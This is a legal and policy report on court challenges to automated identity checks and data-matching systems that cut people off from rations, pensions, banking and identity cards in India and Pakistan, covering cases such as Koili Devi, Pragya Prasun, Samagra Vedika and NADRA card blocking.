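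Koili Devi filed the petition in January 2018 with her daughter Gudiya, a local activist named Taramani and the People's Union for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation. They asked for compensation for Santoshi's death, an independent investigation into starvation deaths across the country, the restoration of every cancelled ration card and an end to compulsory biometric checks for grain. They left the validity of Aadhaar to the five judges already hearing that question.

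The Court proceeded slowly. On 26 March 2018 it told the petitioners to serve the petition on the central government. On 9 December 2019 it suggested a high-powered committee, then gave the states four weeks to report on the complaints system that the National Food Security Act 2013 requires. On 17 March 2021 three judges led by Chief Justice S. A. Bobde issued notice about the cancellations themselves to the central government and every state and union territory. The Quint reported that the petitioners' lawyer, Colin Gonsalves, had pointed out that the government had so far responded only about the complaints system. The judges agreed that the matter was "too serious" to stop at that response.

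None of these orders restored a card or awarded compensation. The March 2021 notice is the latest order found, and it is unclear whether the case is still pending.

The 2019 order also directed complaints towards a weak system. The Act provides for district officers and state food commissions to hear complaints. Global Network for the Right to Food and Nutrition's *Activists welcome India Supreme Court's move to quiz gov't* reproduces a statement by the Right to Food Campaign, an Indian network of activists, which said that states had simply given these titles to existing officials, often from the food department. In those cases, a family would be complaining to the department that had cancelled its card. The Supreme Court had called this practice "most unsatisfactory" in a separate 2018 case.

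The campaign counted 57 starvation deaths and linked 19 of them to cancelled cards, but these findings come from its own investigations. It also attributed all 43.9 million cancellations to a process that began in 2017, whereas the food ministry's total starts in 2013 and does not separate Aadhaar from other causes. The government could settle the matter by publishing the reason for each cancellation. In *Cancellation of Ration Cards Due to e-KYC* (2024), an answer to a member of parliament, the Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food and Public Distribution said it held no data on cards that states had cancelled because of e-KYC, the electronic check of cardholders' identities. It also said it had received no reports of genuine families losing their cards and had advised states to verify each case in the field.

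### Pragya Prasun and the right to digital access

Pragya Prasun, who survived an acid attack, could not complete her bank's identity check. NDTV reported that the bank made an exception for her after an outcry on social media. She and other survivors still petitioned the Supreme Court for rules that would cover people whose cases attract no publicity. The Court heard their petition together with one by Amar Jain, a blind lawyer.

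Banks, phone companies and investment firms in India must verify their customers' identities, a process called KYC ("know your customer"). In the digital version, the customer usually takes a live photograph of her own face, and may have to blink to show that it is not a photograph of a printed picture. Someone with burned eyelids may be unable to blink. A blind customer may not know whether her face is inside the frame, and she cannot read a code on the screen. Many of the websites also don't work with screen readers, which read text aloud. The companies run these checks under rules written by state regulators such as the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), so the petitioners sued the government and the regulators.

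On 30 April 2025 Justices J. B. Pardiwala and R. Mahadevan ruled for the petitioners. SCC Online's *Right to digital access intrinsic component of right to life & liberty* sets out the reasoning. The Court had held in *Rajive Raturi v Union of India* (2024) that accessibility is part of the right to life, dignity and freedom of movement under Article 21. Mahadevan, who wrote the 2025 judgment, observed that people now reach health care, education, banking and welfare largely through digital platforms. He reasoned that people who cannot use these platforms lose the services, so Article 21 must cover digital access. Reading the article together with the guarantees of equality, he concluded that the state has a duty to make its digital systems usable by everyone. The Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act 2016 gave the petitioners a separate, statutory right to reasonable accommodation, meaning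 adjustments that let a disabled person use a service.

This approach helped the petitioners because, under a duty of access, exclusion is itself a breach. The 2018 reasoning treated exclusion as a side issue and did not help ration-card holders in this way.

The judges issued 20 directions. They told the RBI to allow ways of proving liveness other than blinking, and told the authorities to accept thumbprints and keep a paper-based procedure available. Companies must have their systems audited regularly for accessibility and include blind people when they test new apps. The sixteenth direction is the most relevant to automated decisions in general. When an accessibility problem has led to a rejection, a human officer with the power to "override automated rejections" must review it. In effect this requires application of mind, though the direction sets no time limit for the review.

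The Court disposed of both petitions when it delivered the judgment, according to the record of that day's proceedings (Supreme Court of India, *Pragya Prasun & Ors. versus Union of India & Ors*, 2025). It did not keep the case open to supervise compliance, which left the regulators to carry out the directions.

Department of Telecommunications' *Implementation of Hon'ble Supreme Court Judgment dated 30.04.2025* (2025) followed within two weeks, but it only told phone companies to comply and gave them a link to the judgment. Reserve Bank of India's *Compliance with Hon’ble Supreme Court Order dated April 30, 2025* (2025), a circular of a few lines telling banks to take "appropriate measures", did not come until 14 August. The RBI's amendment to its binding rules on the same day was more useful. Under the amendment (Reserve Bank of India, 2025), no bank may reject a KYC application "without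 application of mind", the officer concerned must record the reasons, and the liveness check must not exclude people with special needs. The rules do not specify what banks should use instead of blinking for that check. The amendment also added an express mention of Aadhaar face authentication as a permitted method, although many blind people cannot complete it alone. The national registry of KYC records has since added fields for a customer's disability, according to Court Kutchehry's *Digital KYC Made Easier for Persons with Disabilities*.

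These measures deal mainly with banks and phone companies. Jain returned to the Supreme Court over Aadhaar's own face check, which UIDAI runs. *SC warns Centre, UIDAI of contempt over lack of accessible Aadhaar authentication* (Mohanty, 2026) reported the hearing on 16 November 2026. Jain said that despite the Court's earlier directions there was still no workable solution, and that blind people had to rely on others to authenticate, which reduced their privacy and independence. The judges noted that Aadhaar authentication is essential for rations, pensions and banking, so a person who cannot complete it unaided is in effect excluded from them. They ordered the government and UIDAI to describe the steps taken and technology developed so far, and to give a fixed date for an accessible system. If the government and UIDAI failed to comply, they would face contempt proceedings, which courts use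 to punish disobedience of their orders.

The warning came more than 18 months after the judgment and is not a finding of contempt. However, the Court did ask for a deadline, which it had not done in 2018.

It is uncertain how far the 2025 judgment helps people without a recognised disability. Simte (2025), in *Access Denied*, points out that it does not directly address labourers whose fingerprints have worn away or older people whose irises no longer scan, but argues that its reasoning leaves room for them. The judges mentioned older people, the poor and rural residents in describing the digital divide, but the petitions and most of the directions concerned disability. A labourer would have to rely on Articles 14 and 21 without the support of the 2016 Act. Disabled people are using the same kind of argument in other settings. Bakshi (2026), in *NEET-UG : Supreme Court To Hear Plea Seeking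 Alternative Verification Methods*, reports that the Supreme Court set a hearing for 21 September 2026 on whether a disabled candidate in the medical entrance examination could prove their identity in another way.

### Face checks for mothers' and children's rations

Since 1 July 2025 pregnant women, new mothers and the parents of small children have had to pass a face check to collect food from the state. They receive it at anganwadi centres, government centres that provide childcare and nutrition. Children between six months and three years get take-home rations, as do the women, while children from three to six eat a cooked meal at the centre. The check is part of Poshan Tracker, the app in which anganwadi workers keep their records, and has two stages:

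1. At registration, the worker confirms the person's identity against Aadhaar through e-KYC and takes a live photograph, which the app stores. This happens once.
2. When the person comes for her ration, the worker photographs her again. Face recognition software, which uses machine learning, compares the two pictures. It can do so without a network connection.

Aadhaar records for children under five contain no biometrics, so for a child up to the age of six the app checks the face of a parent or guardian.

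Working offline avoids the connection failures that affect the ration shops' fingerprint scanners, but the app can still fail to match a face. BOOM described a worker asking a woman to pull her scarf over her head because she had worn it that way in the stored photograph. For *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India*, Rizwan (2026) watched a worker spend ten minutes trying to match one woman's face, asking her to wipe off sweat and stand nearer the light. That woman got her ration, but others were turned away. Some children are excluded before any photograph is taken. Decode's *India’s Facial Recognition Drive On Hungry Children Is Erasing Them* (2026) describes a four-year-old in Jharkhand who goes to her centre every day but has no record in the app. She was born in a private hospital, and the government does not recognise the birth certificate her family received.

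These accounts show how the check fails, but neither they nor the official figures show how often. Kishwar and Goyal's *Automating Exclusion* (2026) reports that 76.9 percent of beneficiaries had completed e-KYC by August 2025. By June 2026 nearly 98 percent had completed e-KYC and facial verification, according to South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026), but the ministry gave no data on how many people had received their food late or not at all because of a technical failure. A woman can register successfully and fail the check the following month, and a child missing from the app may also be missing from the total used to calculate the percentage.

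Deccan Herald figures for December 2025 show that about 91 percent of the children had completed the registration paperwork, but only about 53 percent had received the food benefit. The percentages do not match the numbers printed with them, since 27.9 million out of 47.3 million children is 59 percent. Late deliveries or empty stores could also explain part of the gap, so it does not measure failed face matches.

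The Press Information Bureau says the government introduced the check to stop leakage and remove invented beneficiaries. Workers previously kept 11 paper registers, and someone could record a ration that no family had received. A photograph taken at collection makes that harder. However, the app used to let workers skip the face check. Down To Earth's *Mandatory facial recognition for women’s nutrition scheme sparks fears of exclusion* reported that the ministry removed this option when it made the check compulsory. In a proportionality case, the state would have to explain why it could not have kept the option and investigated centres that used it unusually often.

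In a statement reported by Counterview (2025), the Right to Food Campaign argues that the requirement undermines the National Food Security Act and the Supreme Court's orders in the right-to-food litigation. Kishwar and Goyal propose making the check optional and suspending it wherever it excludes people in need.

Petitioners could also argue that Section 7 of the Aadhaar Act does not authorise the second stage, so the legality requirement is not met. The Act defines authentication as a check against UIDAI's central database, while the app can compare a face with a photograph of its own. For children, the 2019 amendment's ban on refusals after a failed authentication offers a stronger argument. The state might reply that the app rejected the mother's face, not the child's, but on that reading the amendment would protect very few of the small children who depend on these rations.

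The Karnataka High Court is hearing a petition to quash the orders that made the face check compulsory. LiveLaw reported that the court also heard that anganwadi workers had received show-cause notices demanding that they explain why they had not used the system. A worker who fears discipline has little reason to hand over food after a failed match. The judges asked the state's Additional Advocate General to look into the matter and report back, but that request does not suspend the requirement or provide anyone with rations.

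### Orders that restored benefits

In May 2020, during the pandemic, the Telangana High Court went much further than the Supreme Court had in Koili Devi's case. According to the Right to Food Campaign, it ordered new ration cards for everyone whose card the state had cancelled without notice, and exempted them from biometric authentication. The state also undertook to keep supplying food to poor people without ration cards until further orders. The lack of notice gave the court a reason to act without first deciding which families were genuine. Gonsalves's side told the Supreme Court about this order at the March 2021 hearing, and the campaign hoped the Supreme Court would make a similar one.

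The Supreme Court can also get quick results for a single household. On 16 June 2026, acting on its own initiative, it directed the state of Odisha to provide all social security benefits to Japa Bhue, a blind man living in poverty, and his 80-year-old mother (Shrivastava, 2026, *Supreme Court Acts Suo Motu For Welfare Of Visually Impaired Man*). On 13 July, 27 days later, the state told the Court that it had extended every benefit the rules allowed and allotted the family housing (Jain, 2026, *Extended Welfare Measures To Blind Man, Aged Mother Living In Poverty*). The Court framed the case around disability and extreme poverty, so it offers little evidence of how judges treat a failed identity check. It does suggest that officials can act within weeks when the Supreme Court names the person they must help.

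### Why some narrow claims succeed

Leaving the validity of Aadhaar unchallenged was evidently not enough to get relief quickly. Neither Koili Devi nor the petitioners in the KYC cases asked the Court to strike down Aadhaar, but three years after filing, Koili Devi had obtained only notices. In the KYC cases, Prasun won 20 directions in about a year, and Jain registered his petition in 2025 and had a judgment by the end of April.

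The facts were much easier to establish in the KYC cases, where nobody disputed that a blind person cannot follow instructions on a silent screen. In her petition, Koili Devi asked the judges to find that a child had starved, which the government denied, and then to draw conclusions about tens of millions of cards. The Court had already refused in 2018 to rely on disputed studies of exclusion.

The KYC petitioners also had a statute that expressly requires accommodation, and their opponents largely agreed with them. According to SCC Online, the authorities said they were committed to accessibility standards. A bank loses little by accepting a thumbprint, whereas restoring every cancelled ration card would have called into question savings that the government had publicly announced.

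In October 2026 the Delhi High Court suspended a requirement that public prosecutors record their attendance with Aadhaar biometrics, as Hindustan Times' *Delhi HC stays order mandating Aadhaar biometrics-enabled attendance for prosecutors* (2026) reported. The interim stay applies only to the prosecutors and spares them the check while the case continues.

The KYC petitioners won changes to the rules, but the effect in practice is less clear. The two circulars and the RBI's amendment do not require companies to report how many disabled customers they reject or how often an officer reverses the software's decision. Jain had to go back to court himself to show that a problem remained.

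A labourer with worn fingerprints could use much of this approach, though she has no equivalent of the disability statute to rely on. She can prove the failure by putting her finger on the scanner in front of an official, the food security law entitles her to the grain, and she need only ask the dealer to use the exception register.

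## Ration cards cancelled by data matching in Telangana

Officials in the southern Indian state of Telangana cancelled about 19 lakh (1.9 million) ration cards from 2016 onwards. Several families, including Bismillah Bee's, went without subsidised grain because the state's data-matching program, Samagra Vedika, had wrongly linked them to a vehicle. A family may not learn of such an error for years, whereas a labourer with worn fingerprints can see when a scanner rejects her.

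According to the Pulitzer Center, the private company Posidex Technologies built the system in 2016 for Hyderabad's police, who wanted profiles of people of interest. The state tested it on ration cards the same year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018. It draws on as many as 30 government databases and does not need Aadhaar numbers. In October 2018, three weeks after the Supreme Court restricted some uses of Aadhaar, Telangana's top information technology official, Jayesh Ranjan, offered the system to the central government. In an email obtained for HuffPost India's *Telangana Offered Its Own 360 Degree Citizen Tracking System To Modi Govt* (2020), he wrote of an "immediate need to look for solutions" that did not depend on Aadhaar. Without an identity number, the program has to rely mainly on names and addresses, which makes it harder to tell two men called Syed apart.

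### From scattered records to a refusal

Telangana has not published the code. Amnesty International worked out the program's likely design from the standard technique, known as entity resolution, and from a presentation the state gave to the World Bank. It probably works like this:

1. The program cleans the records, putting names, addresses and dates into a common format.
2. It sorts similar records into groups and compares only records in the same group. The state had about 380 million records, which make some 72 quadrillion possible pairs. Groups of 1,000 would reduce that to about 190 billion.
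3. For each pair, it measures how closely the names and addresses agree, along with the date of birth, phone number and father's name where the records contain them. A machine-learning model turns these measurements into a score for how likely the two records are to describe one person.
4. It links the pairs that score above a set threshold and gathers the linked records into a profile. Under some methods, if record A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in one profile even though A and C look quite different.
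5. Fixed rules test the profile. A family is ineligible if it owns a four-wheeler or a business such as a shop or rice mill, if a member has a regular job, or if its yearly income is too high. The income limit is 150,000 rupees in rural areas and 200,000 in towns.

The state applies these rules to the whole family, so if one member is falsely matched, the whole family loses its rations. If each adult has a 1 percent chance of a false match with a car owner, and the chances are independent, a household of four adults has an almost 4 percent chance of at least one false match. Large households, which are often poor, face the greatest risk.

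The program can match a person to the right record and still produce a wrong refusal if the record is out of date. For example, a man who sold his car years ago will still be matched to it if nobody updated the register.

### Where to set the threshold

Bee's husband was Syed Ali and the car's owner was Syed Hyder Ali. Clerks often drop or shorten a middle name, so a program that never matched names like these would miss many real car owners. But comparing names is not enough to tell whether a clerk left out "Hyder" or the records describe two men. That requires an address or date of birth.

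Suppose 1,000 families on the ration list in one city do own a car, and the program scores possible matches from 0 to 100. The figures in this table are invented.

| Minimum score for a match | Car owners flagged | Families without a car flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 400 | 10 | 2% |
| 85 | 700 | 70 | 9% |
| 75 | 850 | 400 | 32% |

Lowering the threshold from 95 to 85 flags 300 more car owners and wrongly flags 60 more families. Lowering it further to 75 flags only 150 more owners and wrongly flags another 330 families, because many people have vaguely similar names.

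Amnesty International explains that engineers often choose a threshold by assigning a monetary value to each kind of error and finding the lowest total. The result depends on whose losses they count. For example, if a ration is worth 400 rupees a month and officials count only what the state pays to car owners it has missed, 75 is the best of the three settings. If they also count 400 rupees for each family wrongly cut off, 85 is best. A wrongful cancellation also appears as a saving in the accounts until somebody corrects it. Amnesty International noted that Telangana listed the money saved first in its presentation to the World Bank and mentioned false accusations of fraud much later. This order suggests that the state may have given savings more weight, but it does not show which threshold the state chose.

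### Masood's petition

In 2020 S. Q. Masood, a social activist with the Hyderabad non-profit ASEEM, filed a public interest petition in the Telangana High Court, complaining that the state had cancelled 19 lakh ration cards without giving the holders a hearing. The court dismissed the petition on 18 March 2021 because the government had lifted the pandemic lockdown. The end of the lockdown might have answered a request for emergency food, but it had no bearing on whether the state should have heard people before cancelling their cards. Ten months before the dismissal, by the Right to Food Campaign's account, the same court had ordered new cards for everyone whose card had been cancelled without notice.

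Masood asked the Supreme Court for special leave to appeal, and Justices L. Nageswara Rao and B. R. Gavai heard him on 27 April 2022. His lawyer was Colin Gonsalves, who also represented Koili Devi. According to Deccan Herald, Gonsalves argued that the state had relied on a computer algorithm, held no hearings and violated the *Puttaswamy* judgment. The state's lawyer answered that the cancellations were part of a nationwide exercise. Chowdhury (2022) reported in *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* that the judges reminded the state it was dealing with people who depend on rations, and added, "It is not a luxury litigation".

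In its signed order, the Supreme Court of India called the High Court's ruling "cryptic" and gave the state three tasks. Officials had to verify in the field every card cancelled under the central government's 2016 directives. They also had to consider cardholders' complaints without undue delay. The chief secretary, the state's most senior civil servant, had to file an affidavit describing any field checks made before the cancellations and the action taken since. The case was to return to court in three weeks.

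The order does not mention Samagra Vedika or any other software. The judges did not hold that the cancellations were unlawful, even though a failure to give notice is among the easiest faults to prove from documents, and they restored no cards while the checks went on. They did not consider whether the state needed a statute before combining 30 databases. They also did not ask for the program's code, threshold or error rate, or set conditions for its use on later applicants. Deccan Herald's account of the direction includes a remark that the state had considered 17 parameters before cancelling a card. The remark is not in the signed order, so the state did not have to tell the Court what the parameters were.

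The order was still sensible for the families, because an official can visit a home and check whether there is a car outside without understanding the algorithm. If officials had visited every household and published the results with reasons, they would also have produced better evidence of the program's accuracy than the source code could.

Such a check would have had to separate the program's mistakes from errors with other causes. The Court's order covered cards cancelled under the 2016 directives, and Samagra Vedika was only a pilot in the ration scheme that year. Gonsalves also blamed wrongly entered Aadhaar details. It is not known how many of the 1.9 million cancellations came from data matching, so the evidence does not support press reports that attribute all of them to the algorithm.

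### What the field checks found

The latest figures, which the Pulitzer Center reported, run to July 2022:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Cards cancelled | about 1,900,000 |
| Applications for verification | 491,899 |
| Applications processed | 205,734 |
| Applications approved | 15,471 |

About 7.5 percent of the processed applications succeeded. At that rate the remaining 286,165 would yield another 21,500 or so approvals.

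Applying the 7.5 percent rate to all 1.9 million cards would be a mistake. Families who knew they were eligible had more reason to apply, so the rate seems too high for the rest, but some eligible families had probably moved or never heard about the verification. An approval in 2022 also does not prove that the original cancellation was wrong, since a family can become poorer in six years. The number of approvals is more reliable than any rate derived from it. On review, officials found that more than 15,000 families who had gone without a card were eligible for one.

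The Court had told the state to verify every cancelled card, but these figures count applications. If officials checked only the families who applied, they left out about three-quarters of the cards and shifted the burden from the state, which had cancelled the cards, to people who in many cases had never received a reason.

Other figures are hard to reconcile. Masood told South First (*Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*, 2024) that the chief secretary had informed the Supreme Court of 10 lakh (1 million) new applications from people whose cards the state had deleted. That is twice the number in the table, though it may be from a later date. Parasa (2024), checking a rumour about fresh cancellations, found a local press report that officials had restored only about 983 cards after verification. It is unclear what area the report covers, but 983 is about 1 percent of the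 95,040 cards the state cancelled in 2016 in Medchal district, next to Hyderabad.

No later order in Masood's case has come to light. He said in January 2024 that the Supreme Court was still hearing it.

### The women who went to the High Court

Bismillah Bee and at least four other women filed their own cases in the Telangana High Court, separately from Masood's petition, The Reporters' Collective reported. Bee peels garlic for a living, and her old card entitled her household to as much as 12 kilograms of rice a month at 1 rupee a kilogram, against a market price of about 40. Losing the card could therefore cost the family up to 468 rupees a month.

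Another petitioner, Maher Bee, lives in a rented flat with her husband and five children. Polio paralysed her husband's left leg, and he cannot drive. The family applied for a card in 2018, and three years later officials refused because the family supposedly owned a four-wheeler. She told reporters that she now buys the same subsidised rice from dealers who divert it from the ration scheme and charge her more than three times the price. Samagra Vedika was meant to save money by stopping such leakage.

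In November 2023 the High Court found two of the women, including Maher Bee, eligible. In her case it decided the factual question, which writ courts often avoid, without needing to examine the matching program. But the court said she was eligible whenever the government next issued new cards. The state was not issuing any, so she still had no rice despite the finding. An order to issue her card by a fixed date, or to supply grain in the meantime, would have cost the state almost nothing.

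Very few families had obtained new cards in those years. Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana* quotes Uttam Kumar Reddy, civil supplies minister in the government that took office in December 2023, as saying that the previous government added only about 49,000 in a decade, mostly around by-elections. Reddy was criticising a political opponent, and his totals are hard to reconcile with the 1.9 million cancellations because they show roughly 9 million cards in both 2014 and late 2023. The counts probably cover different sets of cards.

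The women also had an argument about application of mind. Telangana's officials had the power to overrule Samagra Vedika, but officials in several states told The Reporters' Collective that they reject anyone the algorithm identifies as rich, since "people lie and hide their wealth". An official who does this has not considered the individual case, even if they signed the file. Bismillah Bee was arguably treated worse, since officials accepted that the program was wrong about the car and refused her anyway. She was still waiting in January 2024.

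### How the state defends the program

Ranjan told the investigators that the old system of home visits depended on officials' discretion, was opaque and led to corruption. Checking the vehicle register by program does remove the opportunity for bribery that arises when an official decides alone whether a family is poor. But it also removes the family's chance to argue with that official in person. The state could have used the program to choose which homes to visit and cancelled cards only after a visit.

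His accuracy figures are harder to accept. In a 2019 speech he said he could produce a person's whole digital footprint from their name with about 96 percent accuracy. If that means 4 percent of profiles contain an error, about 1.2 million of the state's 30 million residents have a faulty one. The government has separately said that it attributes a vehicle or house to the wrong person in under 5 percent of cases, and that it has corrected most of those errors. The Pulitzer Center compares this with the 7.5 percent of applications approved after the Supreme Court's order and concludes that the real error rate is much higher. But the two percentages measure different things, because the government's figure may cover everyone the program checked and not just the people it rejected.

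In 2024 Ranjan told South First that the algorithm now filtered out up to 95 percent of spurious applications, compared with 84 percent previously. That figure appears to measure sensitivity, which the state could raise just by lowering the threshold, so the increase does not show that fewer people in Bee's position were wrongly excluded. Ranjan also said that the press had found only one genuine applicant who was excluded, although his government had by then approved 15,471 such applicants.

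Another official, G. T. Venkateshwar Rao, told HuffPost India that the Aadhaar judgment did not apply to the system because the system did not use Aadhaar. He also argued that the 2017 privacy judgment allows the state to limit privacy for legitimate aims, including protecting revenue and preventing the waste of welfare benefits. He thought consent was unnecessary because the departments already held the data. Smitha Krishna Prasad, a lawyer at the National Law University in Delhi, replied that a legitimate aim is not enough, because the judgment also requires a law and proportionate means. She argued that a law allowing the transport department to register cars does not allow the food department to use the register for something else.

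Prasad's argument is stronger. Telangana's food security rules exclude car owners, which must imply some power to check for cars. Profiling every resident goes far beyond that, and HuffPost India's reporter watched an official use the system to compile a well-known athlete's family tree. Rao did not identify a statute that authorised any of this. Gonsalves had raised *Puttaswamy* before the Supreme Court, so the judges could have asked for such a statute.

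### Amnesty's attempt to test the software

In 2023 Amnesty International tried to find out how often the matching went wrong. It could not get access to Samagra Vedika, so it planned to test EntityMatch, the general-purpose Posidex product on which the system is based. Customers can send records to EntityMatch over the internet and receive the matches back. The researchers would have submitted invented records, knowing which ones referred to the same person, and varied details such as the number of true matches between batches. They wanted to learn how accurately the software found real duplicates, whether it excluded eligible people arbitrarily, and whether it made more mistakes with some groups than others.

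To make the invented records realistic, the researchers used what journalists had learned about the structure of the state's data through right-to-information requests. They gave up after a year because access to EntityMatch cost too much. A buyer might also have had to sign a confidentiality agreement, which could have prevented publication. Even a completed test would have left doubts about Telangana's version, which may use other settings and certainly uses messier data.

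Others who asked for information had little more success. India's Right to Information Act protects trade secrets, but an authority must still release them if the larger public interest requires it. Amnesty International notes that officials never considered whether it did when they refused to disclose the code. A reporter for The Reporters' Collective was promised a demonstration but got a rapid slide show that she could not record or copy. The food department told Masood that the information technology department did the matching. He then went to see the company himself but did not get a satisfactory answer.

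Unlike them, a court can order the state to produce documents, under conditions of confidentiality if necessary, and can appoint an expert. It is unclear whether the Telangana High Court would want to use these powers. In a dispute over a contract to print ration cards, Justice T. Madhavi Devi held that courts lack the expertise to judge whether sample cards meet technical specifications and must rely on the department's own team, as NewsMeter's *Telangana HC upholds Rosmerta Technologies’ disqualification from smart ration cards tender* (2026) reports. Judges have good reason to defer to the department over a tender, but if they did the same over a false match, the department that refused the food would also decide whether its software was reliable.

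### The next round of applications

While the Supreme Court case was pending, the state kept using the program. In January 2024 it invited applications for new cards and, according to South First, checked them with Samagra Vedika. A government outreach drive had already brought in 20 lakh (2 million) applications. The 2022 order did not bar the state from using the program or require it to tell rejected applicants which record had counted against them.

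Masood asked the new minister for that kind of notice and for manual checks. He also proposed comparing the ration database with Aadhaar and electoral records, provided there was a clear procedure for correcting entries. Using a shared identity number would mean fewer people suffered because of a similar name, but it would expose more people to the linking errors through which Koili Devi's family lost its card.

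The state brought back home visits. The Siasat Daily's *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door* describes teams visiting applicants' homes to check for vehicles and look at electricity bills. If the teams can overrule the program, they would catch an error like the one in Bee's case before it did any harm.

By mid-July 2025, twenty months after the High Court's finding, the state had received more than 28 lakh (2.8 million) applications that year and approved over 3.6 lakh (360,000) cards, according to Murthy's *Telangana* (2025). Deccan Chronicle's *Ration Card e-KYC Mandatory by July 31; No Deadline Extension Yet* (2026) reported that a year later about 10.5 million cards covered 34 million people. There were about 1.5 million fewer cards in December 2023. It is unclear whether Bismillah Bee or Maher Bee has a card. Cardholders have since also had to pass an electronic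 identity check.

### Living people recorded as dead in Haryana

India's Economic Survey, an annual finance ministry report, praised Samagra Vedika in 2019 as an example of what governments could gain by combining their data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Economic Survey praises Telangana for citizens’ data bank*. Several states have built similar systems. The northern state of Haryana uses a family database, usually called Family ID, to decide who receives a pension.

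In September 2022 a 102-year-old man in Haryana staged a wedding procession through the streets to prove he was alive. The state's Family ID database had recorded him as dead, and his old-age pension had stopped. The Reporters' Collective found at least six families in one small part of Chhichhrana village who had lost pensions for similar reasons. The database listed widows and elderly people as dead, and recorded a nine-year-old girl as earning 6 lakh (600,000) rupees a year. The cause of the false entries is unclear, but they could have come from a bad match with a death register or a clerk's typing error. A simple rule can stop a pension when a record contains a date of death, without any machine learning.

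Haryana's chief minister acknowledged that 44,050 of the 63,353 pensioners removed through Family ID, about 70 percent, were eligible. Telangana's 7.5 percent is much lower, but it counts only people who applied and then satisfied officials about their income, jobs and property, while Haryana's figure covers everyone on a list of removed pensioners. Haryana's figure is the more damning measure of a program's output because it means that more than two-thirds of the removals were wrong.

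A pensioner in this position could petition the Punjab and Haryana High Court under Article 226. Her facts would be unusually easy to prove, because a judge could see that she was alive without examining the code or hearing from an expert. The families in Chhichhrana gave Haryana officials sworn, notarised statements that they were living and did not earn the sums in the database, but they still went six months without their pensions.

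## Blocked identity cards and automated welfare removals in Pakistan

Pakistanis whom the state records as foreigners may find the record harder to disprove than Haryana's pensioners did, because their citizenship may depend on where a grandfather lived in the 1970s. The National Database and Registration Authority (NADRA) keeps these records and issues the Computerised National Identity Card (CNIC). Only Pakistani citizens are entitled to a CNIC, unlike India's Aadhaar number, which foreigners living in India can also hold.

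The Express Tribune's *Over 326,000 CNICs cancelled in five years* (2026) reported 255,139 cancellations in 2026, compared with 624 in 2025, based on interior ministry figures. The ministry said Afghan nationals had obtained cards by fraud. The yearly figures add up to about 264,000, not the 326,000 in the headline, and they may leave out cards that NADRA has blocked but not cancelled.

### From a family tree to a blocked card

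NADRA's database links each cardholder to the records of parents, spouse and children. Together these links form a family tree, and young applicants usually establish their citizenship through a parent's record. Suspicion can follow the same links, so that one doubtful entry affects several relatives. A block typically works like this:

1. NADRA receives a reason for doubt. It may be an intelligence agency's report or a conflicting record. For example, the Sindh High Court heard from NADRA that it had put Muhammad Rafiq in its "Alien Category" because he also held a card from NARA, the body that registered foreigners.
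2. NADRA changes the card's status in the central database.
3. A bank or government office sends the card number, often with a fingerprint, to NADRA's verification system, which does not confirm the holder's identity.
4. The holder, who may only now discover the block, takes old family documents to a NADRA office or a verification board.

A flag on an identity card can block a bank transaction automatically without machine learning. The bank's software stops the transaction, so its staff do not consider whether the customer is a citizen. If NADRA's officials entered the flag without examining an agency's report, nobody has independently considered the case.

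In *Muhammad Umar Versus Federation of Pakistan and others* (2017), the Sindh High Court listed what a person cannot do without an identity card. She cannot get a passport, and a polling officer may ask for the card before letting her vote. She also needs it to open a bank account, apply for a job, enter higher education, connect a home to utilities, buy a train ticket or stay in a hotel. Phone companies check new customers' fingerprints against NADRA's records, so a blocked card can also prevent her from getting a mobile connection.

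### Hafiz Hamdullah and the power to decide who is a citizen

In October 2019, NADRA blocked the identity card of Hafiz Hamdullah, a former senator from the religious party Jamiat Ulema-e-Islam-Fazl. *NADRA cancels JUI-F Hafiz Hamdullah's citizenship for being Afghani* quotes the letter in which the authority said it had "cancelled and digitally impounded" the card because he was not a citizen. The broadcasting regulator then told television channels to stop inviting him.

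NADRA relied on Section 18 of the NADRA Ordinance 2000, which lets it cancel, impound or confiscate a card if there is "reason to believe" that the holder was ineligible, obtained more than one card, or has a forged or altered one. NADRA must first ask the holder, by written notice, to show why it should not act. The holder can appeal to the federal government within 30 days of the order.

In May 2021 Chief Justice Athar Minallah of the Islamabad High Court ruled on Hamdullah's petition and ten others. According to Dawn's *Nadra doesn’t have powers to render a citizen stateless* (2021), he noted that nothing on record showed how NADRA or the intelligence agency had concluded that the petitioners were foreigners. He held that NADRA had no power to decide that question, so he did not need to settle where they came from. The Pakistan Citizenship Act 1951 gives the federal government the power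 to deprive someone of citizenship and sets the grounds and procedure for doing so.

*NADRA can’t block, cancel CNICs* (Bashir, 2021) quotes the central finding that NADRA cannot "directly or indirectly" determine the citizenship of someone already registered as a citizen. NADRA can use the ineligibility ground in Section 18 against such a person only after the competent authority has made a final order under the Citizenship Act or confirmed that the person renounced or lost citizenship. Minallah added that anyone born in Pakistan is a citizen by birth, and that the state has to prove any exception.

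The court applied the legality requirement strictly, which helps petitioners challenging a secret flag because they can win without seeing the intelligence report. The court restored all 11 cards, declared the television ban illegal and observed that NADRA had exposed itself to claims for damages. Other people with blocked cards could cite the reasoning, but they had to bring their own cases, and provincial High Courts were free to disagree. The ruling also did not rule out blocks ordered by a competent court, for instance against someone legally declared an absconder.

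### Blocking without notice in Sindh

The Sindh High Court had been more accommodating in Muhammad Umar's case four years earlier. Umar, a Karachi businessman from Chaman, near the Afghan border, received a notice in November 2016 that NADRA had temporarily blocked his identity card. An official looked at his documents and said his data would be restored, but when Umar tried to open a bank account, he learned that it had not been. NADRA's lawyer admitted that no clear provision allowed the authority to block a card.

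The judges agreed that "blocking" appears nowhere in the Ordinance and held that doing it without a hearing was illegal. But they reasoned that a card exists both as a physical object and as a record, so NADRA's power to impound it must cover the record too. It could therefore cut off access to the data if it followed natural justice:

- NADRA must serve a notice and confirm that it arrived, or else publish it on its website and in a newspaper.
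- The holder has at least 15 days to respond.
- If she appears, NADRA must hear her and finish its inquiry within 30 days.
- The final order must contain reasons.

The court sent the judgment to NADRA's headquarters and every regional office for compliance, so it was meant to protect other cardholders too. Three months later, NADRA notified Abbu Hashim, a driver for the Sindh High Court, that it had blocked his card and his wife's. In the notice, NADRA accused them of providing wrong information but gave no details.

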